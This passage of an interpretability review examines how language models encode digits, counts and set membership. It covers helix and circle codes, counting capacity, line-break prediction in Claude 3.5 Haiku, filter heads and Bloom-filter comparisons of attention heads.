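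Whenever the data strongly favoured one shape, it was either a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (which combines two circles). Kumar and colleagues then removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shape again. They called a shape "owned" if the evidence for it grew, and "inherited" otherwise. Of 1,330 cases, 81% were inherited. The shape for a product's last digit was inherited from related quantities in every case tested. In 23 × 17 = 391, for example, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21. Interventions on owned and inherited shapes affected the answer about equally often.

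The 108 concepts include evenness and the number of digits, but Kumar and colleagues did not test ownership for either or report separate results. The shape of digit count would reveal little, because numbers below 100 have only one or two digits, and two averages always lie on a line. The ownership test has a more serious problem with digit count and membership in a fixed set. Both are functions of the number itself, so the average activation for each answer is a weighted average of the activations for individual numbers. Removing the directions for the number would normally remove the answer too, and the test would return "inherited" even if the model used digit count constantly.

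### What each code predicts for the two tasks

The codes differ in what a linear probe could read from them. The table covers the numbers from 1 to 999 and assumes a yes-or-no probe that receives only the code, without noise. The entries are deductions from the geometry, not experimental results.

| Question | Logarithmic line | One circle per digit | Helix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is n even? | No | No | Yes |
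| Is n divisible by 5? | No | No | Yes |
| Is n divisible by 10? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Does n have three digits? | Yes | Yes, if a missing digit counts as 0 | Yes, from the line |
| Is n in {14, 203, 377, 851}? | No | No | No |

A line fails on the first three questions because a probe has only one threshold. A circle with ten marks also fails on evenness, because even and odd digits alternate around it and no straight cut gets more than 60% right. It fails on divisibility by 5 because 0 and 5 are on opposite sides. A circle with period 2 puts all the even numbers at one point, and a circle with period 5 puts all the multiples of 5 at one point. The near-perfect probes for evenness in Llama 3 8B therefore imply that the model uses more than just a ten-mark circle to represent the last digit.

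The periods 2, 5 and 10 together are also just enough to distinguish the digits 2, 3, 5 and 7 from the other six, without any information about primes.

For digit count, a single threshold between 99 and 100 on the logarithmic line separates two-digit from three-digit numbers. In a per-digit code, the probe has to detect that the leading digits are absent. If the model represents 47 as 047, the probe can check whether the hundreds digit is at 0 on its circle. If the model instead represents the missing hundreds digit as the centre of the circle, a linear probe fails because the centre lies inside the ring formed by the digits 1 to 9.

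The two codes also predict different mistakes. On a noisy line, the probe should confuse numbers just above and below 100. On a noisy hundreds circle, the neighbours of 0 are 1 and 9, so the probe should sometimes mistake 950, but rarely 450, for a number with fewer than three digits.

In the helix, 7, 107 and 207 have the same position on all four circles, so only their position on the line can indicate how many digits they have. The probe fails on the arbitrary set because numbers that differ by 100 differ only along the line. Since 14 is a member and 114 is not, the probe would have to score smaller numbers higher along the line, but 203 is a member and 103 is not, which requires the opposite. A code with one circle per digit fails for the same reason as a linear classifier on the raw digits.

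*Convergent Evolution* tested the predictions about remainders, but none of the studies described here tested whether digit count comes from a line, from missing digits or from a separate feature. An experiment on numbers up to 999 could remove either the line or the circles from the activations and then train new probes for evenness and digit count. If the helix is the whole code, probes should still be able to read digit count but not evenness after the circles are removed, and the reverse after the line is removed. If probes can read digit count after either removal, the model must represent it in some other way, as the break at 100 in GPT-J suggests.

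## Counts the model has to compute

Llama 3 can store the digit count of 980 in the learned vector for that token. It has no single vector for a forty-digit number, so it must work out the digit count as it reads. Llama 3 splits such a number into fourteen tokens, thirteen with three digits and one with a single digit, and has to add up their lengths. Gemma splits the same number into forty tokens and has to count them. Most research on running counts uses lists, letters or lines of text instead of digits, but the problem is the same.

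### What attention can count

Attention is split into units called heads, each of which outputs a weighted average of vectors from the current and earlier positions. Averaging makes counting difficult because ten copies of a token have the same average as twenty. To tell them apart, a head needs a landmark that occurs only once, such as the token that opens the text. If the head spreads its attention evenly over the landmark and n items, the landmark gets a weight of 1/(n + 1), and later parts of the network can recover n from that weight. But the difference in weight between neighbouring counts shrinks quickly as n grows, from 0.0076 between 10 and 11 items to 0.0001 between 100 and 101.

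The number of dimensions matters when a list mixes different tokens. Suppose that c_v of the n tokens are of type v, with vector e_v. An even average over the list is then

Σ (c_v/n) e_v.

A linear readout can exactly recover every type's share only if no e_v is a weighted average of the others, with negative weights allowed. With m types, the vectors need at least m − 1 dimensions. A head could avoid this limit by attending only to the landmark and the type being counted, but it would again have to distinguish 1/101 from 1/102.

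These limits apply to simple methods, but a transformer has other methods, including signals for position. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* reviews the formal theory, including work by Yehudai and colleagues on counting. It concludes that no result predicts or forbids counting at any particular length in the models people use, which differ from the idealised ones in training and architecture, so the researchers measured the limit.

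### Counting capacity

They gave each model a string of identical items, such as a row of a's with commas between them, and asked how many there were. They tried every length in ascending order and marked each answer xₙ as 1 if it was exactly right and 0 otherwise. A model's counting capacity is the length τ that maximises

Σ_{n≤τ} [xₙ log p₁ + (1 − xₙ) log(1 − p₁)] + Σ_{n>τ} [xₙ log p₂ + (1 − xₙ) log(1 − p₂)],

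where the success rate p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. They accepted a boundary only if two success rates fitted the record better than one, after a penalty for the extra parameters.

Across 205 models, the median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. The median rose 1.6-fold between the earliest and latest release years, while the amount of text the models could accept grew about 80-fold. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range of item counts one-tenth as wide as the capacity. The first wrong answer was usually an isolated error at a lower count, so Sato's zero-error horizon would be shorter than the capacity for most models.

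Capacity also depends on the symbols. One frontier model counted a's up to 89 when commas separated them but only up to 19 when section signs did. A mechanism that counted abstract items would have the same capacity with either separator. In a comparison of 16 models and 11 ways of writing the items, however, the choice of model accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and the way of writing the items for only 6%. Among six open models with similar capacities, the shares were 39% and 30%.

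Across 77 models that can run with or without written reasoning, turning it on produced a median change in capacity of zero, although it took a median of 224 times as many tokens. The researchers think this is because a note such as "37 so far" is useless when nothing distinguishes the 37th item from the 38th.

Results on lists of different words support this. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) told three models to enumerate the words before giving the total. On lists of 10 to 15 words, accuracy was between 97% and 100%, much higher than when the models answered directly. These lists are shorter than most models' capacities, so the comparison isn't exact. If the explanation is right, a model that reasons in writing should count the digits of a long varied number more reliably than those of a long row of 1s.

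### Reading the count and changing it

*A minimal probe* also looked for the count in the activations of six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. It trained a linear regression at each of four depths on the activation at the last token of the prompt. In early layers, the rounded prediction matched the true count 69% to 96% of the time, depending on the model. By the last layer, the match rate dropped by 20 to 50 percentage points.

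Reading a count from the activations is weak evidence here that the model has counted, because the count can be inferred from the prompt's length. When the items are identical, a probe that detected only the last token's position would recover the count perfectly. The researchers partly address this with sequences that mix a target item with other items. Probes could then recover the target's count and the total length separately, along nearly perpendicular directions, so the activations do hold a count that isn't just position. But the models answered only 10% to 48% of these questions correctly, even though the counts were far below their capacities.

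The researchers also took the regressions they had fitted on sequences within a model's capacity and applied them to sequences slightly beyond that capacity. At the earliest layer, the prediction still rose with the true count, but only 0.3 to 0.5 times as steeply in five models and 0.06 times as steeply in the sixth. At the last layer, the prediction fell in all six models as the true count rose. They call this a collapse, in which early layers keep a rough signal of the count and later layers fail to turn it into an answer.

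The collapse may come partly from the probe. When Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15, it predicted about 10 for all of them and was never right. When they left only one length between 11 and 14 out of training, the probe identified that length correctly more than 70% of the time. So the activations did encode the longer counts, but in a form the first probe could not extrapolate to. If counts lie on a curve, a straight line fitted to the first part will predict the rest poorly, and where the curve turns, its predictions may even fall as the count rises. Training probes on counts both below and above capacity would show how much of the collapse remains.

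Interventions are better evidence of what the model uses. The researchers first changed the readable coordinate at the last token to values for other counts within the model's capacity. This essentially never changed the answer. They then shifted the count at every item position from the middle layers onward. In three of the six models, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 for each one-item shift in the count, while shifts in random directions had little effect. The answer did not move in the other three. For counts beyond the model's capacity, the effect fell to 0.1 or less.

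The models also seem to store the running count in their activations at the most recent items. The researchers replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of another length, then let the list continue. If those activations hold the count, the model should answer with the other sequence's count plus the number of new items. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss gave exactly this answer in 10 of 13 trials, Gemma 4 26B in 9 of 20, and the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss in 7 of 18. Activations from a sequence with the same count changed nothing. Together, the interventions suggest that these models build up the count across the items and read it from there in the middle layers. The count that a probe finds at the last token may be a by-product.

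### Three explanations of correct counts and wrong answers

Several studies have found the correct count in a model's activations even when the model answers wrongly. One explanation is that the count doesn't affect the scores the output layer gives to the digits. This layer multiplies the final activation h by a matrix with a row u_t for each token t, which gives each token a score u_t·h. If the count lies along a direction perpendicular to the rows for the digits, changing the count doesn't change their scores.

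Garcia (2026) argues for this account in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*. He asked models questions such as how many cats a passage mentions, with dogs and other animals as distractors. In one check, a linear probe on final-layer activations identified the correct digit from 1 to 9 every time, while the model's output layer ranked it first among the nine only 10% of the time, about as often as guessing would. In Qwen3-8B, the cosine between the probe's direction and the output layer's number rows was at most 0.032 at every layer and averaged 0.016, compared with 0.013 for random directions.

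In his most direct test, he retrained only the nine digit rows of Qwen3-8B. This raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when only digits were allowed as answers. The retraining did not change the activations, so they must already have contained information about the count that the original rows did not use.

The gap between 100% and 10% overstates the problem, because in all 600 prompts of the main test, the highest-scoring token at the tested position was not a digit. In a chat format, the first token was the right digit 22% of the time, but accuracy reached 91% once the model could write a longer reply. The 100% figure is also hard to reconcile with the repair's lower accuracy. A linear classifier for nine digits has the same form as the nine retrained rows, so both should be about equally accurate on the same prompts. Garcia attributes the lower figure partly to competition from the rest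 of the vocabulary, but the test compared only the scores of digits.

The misalignment is also present when the model mostly answers correctly. On questions in more natural language, Qwen3-8B was right 88.7% of the time, although the cosine was still only 0.015. Garcia also fine-tuned only the feed-forward parts of the model, which process each position separately. Accuracy in free generation rose to 96%, but the correct digit still ranked 3,384th when he applied the output layer to the final activation. The model can evidently learn to answer without making the count readable from that activation.

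Datta and colleagues propose instead that late layers suppress a correct answer. They used the logit lens, which applies the output layer to activations from earlier layers to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. For questions about how often a letter occurs in a word, they tracked the probability of the model's eventual answer minus that of the correct one. In Qwen2.5-3B, the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer widened this gap by about 4 percentage points, and the last layer's attention and feed-forward parts widened it by about 9 and 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the effect came from the last layer's feed-forward part, which added about 7.5 points.

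However, the experiment measured the gap only on questions the model got wrong, where the wrong answer must be ahead by the last layer. Qwen2.5-3B answers "1" almost regardless of the word. A layer that only strengthened this tendency would widen the gap on every wrong answer, even if it had no access to the correct count. The experiment shows where the model settles on its answer, but not that the correct answer was ahead until then.

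The same model may also lose some information about the count before it answers. Probes recovered the letter count more than 80% of the time at the word's last token, but less than 80% of the time at the prompt's last token, where the model has to answer. This conflicts with Garcia's finding that probes were nearly perfect at the answer position, though letters inside tokens may well be harder to track than whole words.

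The third account is that models fail in different ways. Ait Hou and colleagues gave seven models the same 1,300 lists, with 3 to 15 items each, and trained probes on the last layer's activation at the answer position. In the table, the parity gap is the accuracy on lists of 10, 12 and 14 items minus the accuracy on lists of 11, 13 and 15, averaged over all types of list. The other columns cover only lists of common English words.

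| Model | Correct answers | Parity gap, in points | Wrong answers that were too low | Probe correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 58% | +36 | 75% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% | +40 | 46% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86% | +10 | 11% | 86% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 32B | 45% | +39 | 92% | 93% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 38% | +24 | 94% | 90% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 30% | +5 | 95% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% | −24 | 99% | 96% |

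When the total was odd, the smaller Qwen models and Gemma tended to answer with a nearby even number. On common words, Qwen2.5 32B was always right for ten items but only 5% of the time for eleven. OLMo often gave the same few mid-range totals, and Llama nearly always answered too low. These error patterns don't simply follow model families, since the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 lacks the preference for even numbers. Splitting words into more tokens doesn't explain the errors either, because every model did better on random strings, which took about four times as many tokens per item as common words. However, random strings are also easier to tell apart, so this result doesn't completely rule out tokenization as a cause.

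Common English words mostly take one token each, so the position of the last token nearly determines the length of the list. The probes could therefore succeed on wrong answers by using position, even if the model has not kept the count. Ait Hou and colleagues checked their probes against shuffled labels, which rules out chance but not this explanation. An untrained baseline would be a better control.

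A probe trained to predict the model's wrong answer was right only 40% to 76% of the time. This doesn't mean that the activation favours the true count, because Qwen writes 12 as two tokens and only has to choose the 1 at the answer position. The second digit, where the error occurs, may depend on processing that hasn't happened yet.

One test for a shared cause was to reverse the output of a late feed-forward part and halve its size. This corrected 20% of the held-out errors on odd lengths in Qwen2.5 32B and 25% in the 14B version, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2 27B, which makes the same kind of error. When the change was also applied to questions the model had answered correctly, Qwen2.5 32B gained 84 correct answers and lost 182. Pushing the activations towards their average for the correct total worked in Gemma too, correcting up to 28% of its errors, but accuracy on questions it had previously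 got right fell from 100% to 35%.

### Where the explanations conflict

If the errors come from misalignment, meaning the output layer can't read the direction that encodes the count, the logit lens should never show the correct answer. If late layers suppress the answer, it should appear in the middle layers and disappear near the end. In Garcia's own results for Qwen3-8B, the logit lens gave the correct answer at the last token 41.6% of the time at layer 26 and 38.6% at the final layer. By layer 26, the model had partly translated the count into a form the output layer could read, and it lost little of this afterwards. Misalignment therefore can't be complete, and late suppression explains few of the errors on this task.

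List counting gives more support for suppression, at least in Qwen. Ait Hou and colleagues found that the correct digit gained probability in the middle layers and lost it in late ones, and that changing a late layer did correct some answers. According to *A minimal probe*, Venkatesh (2026) also found that a late feed-forward part overwrites near-exact counts in Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. But the effect was weak in Gemma 2 27B, which conflicts with the claim by Datta and colleagues that suppression by the last layers is common to Llama, Qwen and Gemma. They tested Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on counting letters, so model size or task might explain the difference.

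The interventions in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* are a problem for both accounts. Within a model's capacity, where it usually answers correctly, changing the count a probe can read at the last token had no effect. A probe can therefore find an unused copy of the count even when counting works. Finding such a copy behind a wrong answer doesn't show that the model had the right answer and failed to output it, because the copy the model uses, which is spread across the items, may be wrong.

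### How a model fits text to a line

Models can also use a count they never have to report. Many training documents, such as emails and source code, break lines at a fixed width, so a model that continues one has to predict where the next break falls. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku makes this prediction.

In the main example, lines are at most 50 characters wide, the current line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including its space and full stop, but only eight remain, so the model should start a new line. A shorter word such as "tin" would fit. The model isn't given the line width or the number of characters in each token, so it has to work out both.

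The model first computes the number of characters in the current line so far. Each token's learned vector contains information about the token's length, and several attention heads in the first layer combine these lengths. Each head attends to the last line break for a certain number of tokens after it, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of attention on the line break indicates roughly how many tokens the line contains. The head converts this into characters at about four per token and adjusts for unusually long or short tokens. Five heads in the first layer predict the character count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers raise this to 0.97.

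This is the landmark method, with the line break as the landmark. It would also suit digit counting in Llama 3, which splits a long number into tokens of exactly three digits, except perhaps the last.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation among the averages. Within those dimensions, the averages form a curve that resembles a helix. A linear regression still predicts the count with an R² of 0.985, so a high R² doesn't show that a model represents a quantity along a straight line. The researchers made little progress with one-dimensional probes at first.

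A curve has two advantages. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would require either very long vectors or very small steps. A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. It also lets the model compare two counts by rotation. In a simplified version with a single circle, let the current count i have the angle θi and the line width k the angle θk. If an attention head rotates the first by θε and takes the dot product, the result is

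cos(θ(k − i − ε)),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain. On a straight line, the head could only multiply i by k, and the product would have no peak at the end of the line.

The model stores the width of each completed line at the line break that ends it. Attention heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads then rotate the current count to match a slightly larger width. Before the rotation, the directions for matching counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 for widths just above the current count. These heads therefore attend strongly to the earlier line break when the current line is almost full.

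The model needs several heads to tell how many characters remain on a line, because each head's response rises and falls as the line fills up. The first boundary head, for example, responds almost equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters. Other heads peak at different counts, and the heads' combined output distinguishes all the counts in the range.

The last step compares the remaining space r with the length w of the next word. Near the end of the network, the model represents r and w along almost perpendicular directions, so a single hyperplane can separate cases where r ≥ w from cases where r < w. A classifier built on this hyperplane ranked a real line break above a non-break 91% of the time. Some of its errors come from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

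Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses the curve. In the aluminum example, they replaced the average activation for 42 characters with the average for another count, and the predicted probability of a line break changed accordingly. Changing only the six dimensions was enough. Removing these dimensions harmed the prediction of line breaks but had little effect on other tokens. The replacement moved the activation from one point on the curve to another, whereas the failed changes at the last token in *A minimal probe* moved it along a fitted line that may leave the curve. The two experiments also differ in model, task and layer, so geometry is only one possible reason for the different outcomes.

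They also used the mechanism to predict an error. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@", which marks the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum example without changing the line lengths drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect and a few, mainly from code, had a large one. Strings that drew more attention away from the line break tended to change the prediction more.

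### Counting down to a target

In 2026, researchers found a similar mechanism in Llama 3.1 70B. They asked the model to write a sentence of a fixed length ending in a given word, which requires it to plan for that word while tracking how far away it is. They isolated a "countdown subcircuit", a small part of the network that compares the current position with the target length and estimates how much remains. It uses the same geometric arrangement as the line-break mechanism, although the task and the model's developer are different.

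A search of ordinary text with unsupervised probes then found other uses of the countdown, including tasks where the model has to infer the target length from context. The countdown may therefore be a general way of working towards a known length, which could also apply to writing a number with a given number of digits.

Models may also track how much output remains when no length is stated. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, report that models linearly encode this quantity. They also note that step-by-step solutions tend to take a predictable number of tokens, so some of the signal could come from the question type and current position rather than a countdown to a planned end.

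## How attention heads test membership

To test membership, a model only has to find one element in the list that matches, whereas counting requires it to combine the elements into a total. Attention suits membership testing because every head compares one position in the text with the earlier ones.

### Comparing 5 with each element

In the prompt "Does the set {2, 3, 5, 7} include 5?", the second 5 comes after the list, so its position can draw on every element. An attention head multiplies the activation there by a learned matrix to get a query q, and multiplies the activation at each position i by another matrix to get a key kᵢ. The score of position i is

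sᵢ = q·kᵢ / √d,

where d is the number of dimensions in the head. The weight of position i is e^(sᵢ) divided by the sum of e^(sⱼ) over all positions. The head then outputs an average of a third set of vectors, the values, using these weights.

In a small example, the keys for the ten digits lie on a circle, 36° apart, with the key for 5 at 180° and the key for 7 at 252°. Each digit's query points in the same direction as its key and is long enough to give a score of 30 when the two match. The first token in the text gets a score of 27 for every query, which a third coordinate can provide. The table omits the other words in the prompt.

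| Position | Score, query 5 | Weight, query 5 | Score, query 8 | Weight, query 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening token | 27 | 0.05 | 27 | 0.94 |
| 2 | −9.3 | 0.00 | −24.3 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 9.3 | 0.00 | −30 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 30 | 0.95 | −9.3 | 0.00 |
| 7 | 9.3 | 0.00 | 24.3 | 0.06 |

If each list element has a value of 1 and the opening token a value of 0, the head outputs 0.95 for 5 and 0.06 for 8. A later layer can turn this into "yes" or "no" with a threshold at one half. The opening token is essential because the weights always add up to 1. Without it, when the query is 8, the head would put almost all the weight on 7 and output 1.

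The example also shows how such a head can go wrong. The key for 7 is close to the query for 8 and takes 6% of the weight. Among the ten digits, at most two elements can be that close. In a list of larger numbers with similar keys, sixteen elements this close to the query would together outweigh the opening token, and the head would wrongly signal a match.

### Why the set needs no vector of its own

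A model could instead add the elements' vectors and compare the query with the sum. Since addition ignores order, {2, 3, 5, 7} and {7, 5, 3, 2} have the same sum. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), a survey of how networks combine features, describes this as a good way to represent unordered sets. The inner product of the sum with an element's vector is roughly 1 if the element is present and 0 if it is absent. *Attention as Binding* (2025) likewise describes sets as pure sums of vectors, whereas a sequence also ties each element to its position.

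Summing the vectors of a set's elements fails as a membership test when the ten digits lie on a circle. The vectors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 add up to (−1.31, 0.95). The inner product of this total with each digit's vector is 1.31 for 3 and 5, 0.50 for 2 and −0.50 for 7, but 1.62 for 4, which is not in the set. The same method would work perfectly if the ten digits had perpendicular vectors. A sum needs nearly perpendicular vectors because it merges all the elements, while attention keeps a separate key for each one and can work in far fewer dimensions.

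A model may therefore answer membership questions reliably without any single activation that represents the set {2, 3, 5, 7}. A probe for such an activation could fail even though the model handles sets well. Attention can also ignore order if the keys contain no information about position, but list order affects models' answers, which suggests that positional information affects the computation somewhere.

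### Heads that select items

The best evidence for this kind of comparison in large models comes from the related task of selecting list items that meet a condition. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B lists such as "Bus, Peach, Scooter, Phone, Pen" and asked it to find the fruit (*LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, ICLR 2026). At the last token of the prompt, certain attention heads attended mainly to "Peach".

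To test whether these heads cause the answer, researchers ran the model on two prompts with different lists. The first prompt asked for a fruit. The second asked for a vehicle, but its list also contained one fruit. The researchers saved the heads' queries from the first prompt and inserted them while the model processed the second. If the queries hold the condition "is a fruit", the model should name the fruit in the second list.

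Changing one head often didn't change the answer, because other heads counteracted it. Sen Sharma and colleagues therefore gave each head an on-off switch and trained all the switches together on 1,024 examples. The training raised the score of the target item, lowered the scores of the others and penalised each additional head selected. The 79 selected heads, which the researchers call filter heads, make up less than 2% of the total and are mostly in the middle layers.

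Replacing the queries of all 79 heads made the model rank the target item highest in 86% of 512 trials. Replacing the queries of 79 randomly chosen heads never had this effect. The score also stayed close to 80% when the list contained seven other items.

The heads had been found with kinds of object, but they also worked for some other conditions.

| Condition | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
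| Kind of object | 86% | 82% |
| Person's profession | 84% | 77% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% | 41% |
| Person's nationality | 50% | 31% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% | 2% |

Placing an instruction to recall the nationalities or countries before the list raised Llama's scores on those two conditions to 63% and 67%. The comparison apparently depends on whether the model has already added the relevant fact to the item's activation. In Gemma, queries also transferred between English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai prompts, with scores from 76% to 85%, and between single-line and bulleted lists.

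A query taken from a prompt about fruit could match "Peach" better than "Scooter" either because it holds the condition "fruit" or because it holds that prompt's answer, such as "Plum". To rule out the second explanation, Sen Sharma and colleagues took queries from prompts whose lists contained no fruit, and the score was still 80%. They also tested the keys by inserting the query for "fruit" and then swapping the keys of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model chose the unrelated item in 78% of trials. These results support the account in which the query holds the condition and each key holds information about its item.

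Adding two queries acted roughly like "or". With the sum of the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle", the model picked the one item that was a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of trials. The previous example also used a sum of vectors, but in the list rather than the query. In principle, a model could store a small set as a query for "2 or 3 or 5 or 7", but the experiment combined only two conditions at a time and didn't test numbers.

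### When the question comes first

When the question precedes the list, the condition is already in context as the model processes each item. Transferring queries from one such prompt to another almost never worked, although Llama answered correctly 99.3% of the time in either order. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model checks each item against the condition as it processes it and stores the result as a "flag" in the item's activations.

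They tested this by replacing the activations at every item with those for the same word in a neutral text, which removes any flag. Accuracy fell to 46% when the question came first, but only to 96% when it came last. They also made a single wrong item carry the flag. With the question first, the model consistently chose this item when they made the accompanying change at the end of the prompt in an early layer. With the question last, moving the flag made no difference. The 46% accuracy without flags suggests that the model also uses another method, and the filter heads do stay partly active in these prompts.

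The two methods would also apply to "Is 5 in {2, 3, 5, 7}?" Here, the number comes first, so each element can attend back to it, and the element 5 can store a flag marking the match. The last token then only has to detect whether any element is flagged, so a researcher who looked for the comparison at the end of the prompt would miss it.

### Selecting an item and testing for one

A filter takes a list C and a condition ψ and returns the items in C that satisfy ψ. Testing whether 5 is in C can be done by filtering C with the condition "x equals 5" and checking whether the result is empty. Unlike the selection tasks, this test uses a condition about identity instead of meaning, and its output is "yes" or "no" instead of an item.

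The filter heads may be poorly suited to both parts. They had almost no effect on rhymes, and their attention did not follow the correct items in examples that required counting letters or ordering words alphabetically. By analogy, they may not help a model find the three-digit number in a list unless the model already represents digit count as a property of the number.

One of the paper's six tasks asks a yes-or-no question about membership, such as "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?" Even the heads that the researchers found by searching on this task transferred the condition poorly. The researchers also switched off the heads they had found for each task by letting the last token attend only to the opening token through those heads.

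| Task | Heads switched off | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy with random heads off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Select the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Say whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The researchers chose only test items that the model answered correctly before this change. They conclude that the model probably answers the yes-or-no question in another way.

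However, the ablation removed only the 21 heads found for the yes-or-no task, and those may be the wrong ones. It also blocked attention only from the last token. In "Do you see a kitchen appliance in the list above?", the model can compare the condition with the items as soon as it has read "appliance", then pass the result to the last token through other heads. In the worked example, too, the comparison takes place at the number. The experiment is therefore good evidence that testing for a match does not work like selecting one at the last token, but it doesn't rule out filter-like comparison.

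### Bloom filters

Heads that match identical tokens are closer to what answering "Does the set include 5?" requires. In the preprint *The Anxiety of Influence*, Balogh (2026) studied such heads in small models and compared them with Bloom filters, which test membership using little memory (Bloom, 1970).

A Bloom filter is a row of m bits, all 0 at first. It uses k rules called hash functions, each of which assigns an element to one of the bits. Adding an element sets its bits to 1. To test an element, the program checks its bits. If any is 0, the element is definitely absent. If all are 1, it is probably present, but other elements may have set the same bits.

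Take eight bits, numbered from 0 to 7, and two hash functions, the remainders of x and 3x after division by 8. Adding 2, 3, 5 and 7 sets every bit except 0 and 4. The number 4 maps to bit 4 both times, so the filter correctly reports that it is absent. But 6 maps to bits 6 and 2, which are both 1, so the filter wrongly reports that it is present. After n elements, the rate of such false positives is about

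p ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))ᵏ,

or 40% in this example. The actual share is half, since 1, 6 and 9 are false positives and 0, 4 and 8 are not.

### Heads that respond to repeated tokens

Balogh gave GPT-2 small 100 sentences that repeat a word, such as "The doctor examined the patient and the doctor prescribed medicine", and measured the attention from the second occurrence to the first. In four of the model's 144 attention heads, the repeated word attended to its earlier occurrence 51 to 146 times as strongly as non-repeated words attended to a random earlier position. The next head's ratio was 2.7, and a network with random weights had no heads like these four.

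A Bloom filter produces more false positives as it fills up, so Balogh varied the number of distinct tokens in the text. He then presented new tokens and counted a false positive whenever a head's attention exceeded 0.1. In his first test, texts with more distinct tokens were also longer, and one head, L3H0 (head 0 in layer 3), followed the Bloom formula with an R² of 0.99. When he padded every text to 200 tokens, the head no longer followed the formula.

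| Distinct tokens | L0H1 | L0H5 | L1H11 | L3H0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 62.7% | 100% |
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 100% |
| 50 | 1.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.0% | 100% | 100% |
| 180 | 4.0% | 0.7% | 100% | 100% |

L3H0 attended to the earlier text whether or not the new token had occurred in it, just like ordinary heads that Balogh used as controls. He reclassified L3H0 as a head that attends broadly to earlier text. The head's original curve had come from the length of the text, even though the fit was almost perfect.

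L1H11 still fits the formula, with an R² of 1.0, m of about 5 bits and k of 0.86. But the formula has two adjustable parameters, and only the first two of the five data points are below 100%, so a near-perfect fit was almost guaranteed. The curve also has a simpler description, in which each distinct token has an independent 18% chance of being a near match for the new one. The false-positive rate would then be 63% for five tokens and 98% for twenty. This is the Bloom formula with one hash function, so the curve is consistent with both a small memory filling up and a head that makes many loose comparisons.

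L0H1 and L0H5 don't behave like Bloom filters. Balogh notes that a 64-bit filter, with one bit for each dimension of the head, would have a false-positive rate above 94% at 180 tokens, and he leaves open how the heads do so much better. A possible explanation from the attention account is that each token has its own 64-dimensional key, so the head doesn't have to compress all 180 tokens into 64 dimensions. The keys only need to differ enough for the matching one to score highest.

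His data on similar words fit this account too. In 1,284 sentences, he replaced the repeated word with words whose vectors were similar to its own to varying degrees. At a cosine similarity of 0.9, as between "chapter" and "sections", the false-positive rates were 37% for L0H5, 58% for L0H1 and 85% for L1H11. At 0.4, all three were between 0% and 1%. In an ordinary Bloom filter, similar elements are no more likely to collide than others, but a comparison of queries with keys makes more mistakes when the vectors are close. His target words were nouns, verbs and adjectives, but if the tokens for neighbouring numbers also have similar vectors, such heads should mistake 398 for 399 more often than for 734. A membership test could easily check this.

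In ordinary text, the three remaining heads attended 23 to 54 times as strongly to repeated tokens as to others. Heads that met Balogh's criteria also appeared in GPT-2 medium, GPT-2 large and Pythia-160M, mostly in early layers. He acknowledges that researchers had found the three heads in GPT-2 small in 2022 and called them duplicate-token heads because they attended to repeated names. He adds that they also respond to other kinds of repeated tokens.

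It is less clear whether the models use these heads for membership. Balogh replaced the outputs of all four original candidates with their averages. Perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, rose by 9% on sentences with a repeated word and by 13% on sentences without one. The heads evidently help the model predict text, but they help at least as much when no word repeats. All the evidence also comes from models with at most 708 million parameters, far smaller than the models researchers have asked about sets.

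### Has the token appeared, or is the number in the set?

Checking whether a token has appeared before is a set-membership test. At position t, the set {x₁, …, xₜ₋₁} contains all earlier tokens, and the test is whether xₜ belongs to it. The order of the earlier tokens and the number of times each one occurs don't matter. A head like L0H5 performs this check almost perfectly at the loads Balogh tested.

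It is seldom the question that a prompt asks, though. Consider this one:

> Ann removed 5 from the list, which left {2, 3, 7}. Does the set include 5?

The token 5 has appeared, but the number 5 is not in the set. To answer correctly, the model has to limit the comparison to the tokens between the braces, so the keys must also encode where each token belongs.

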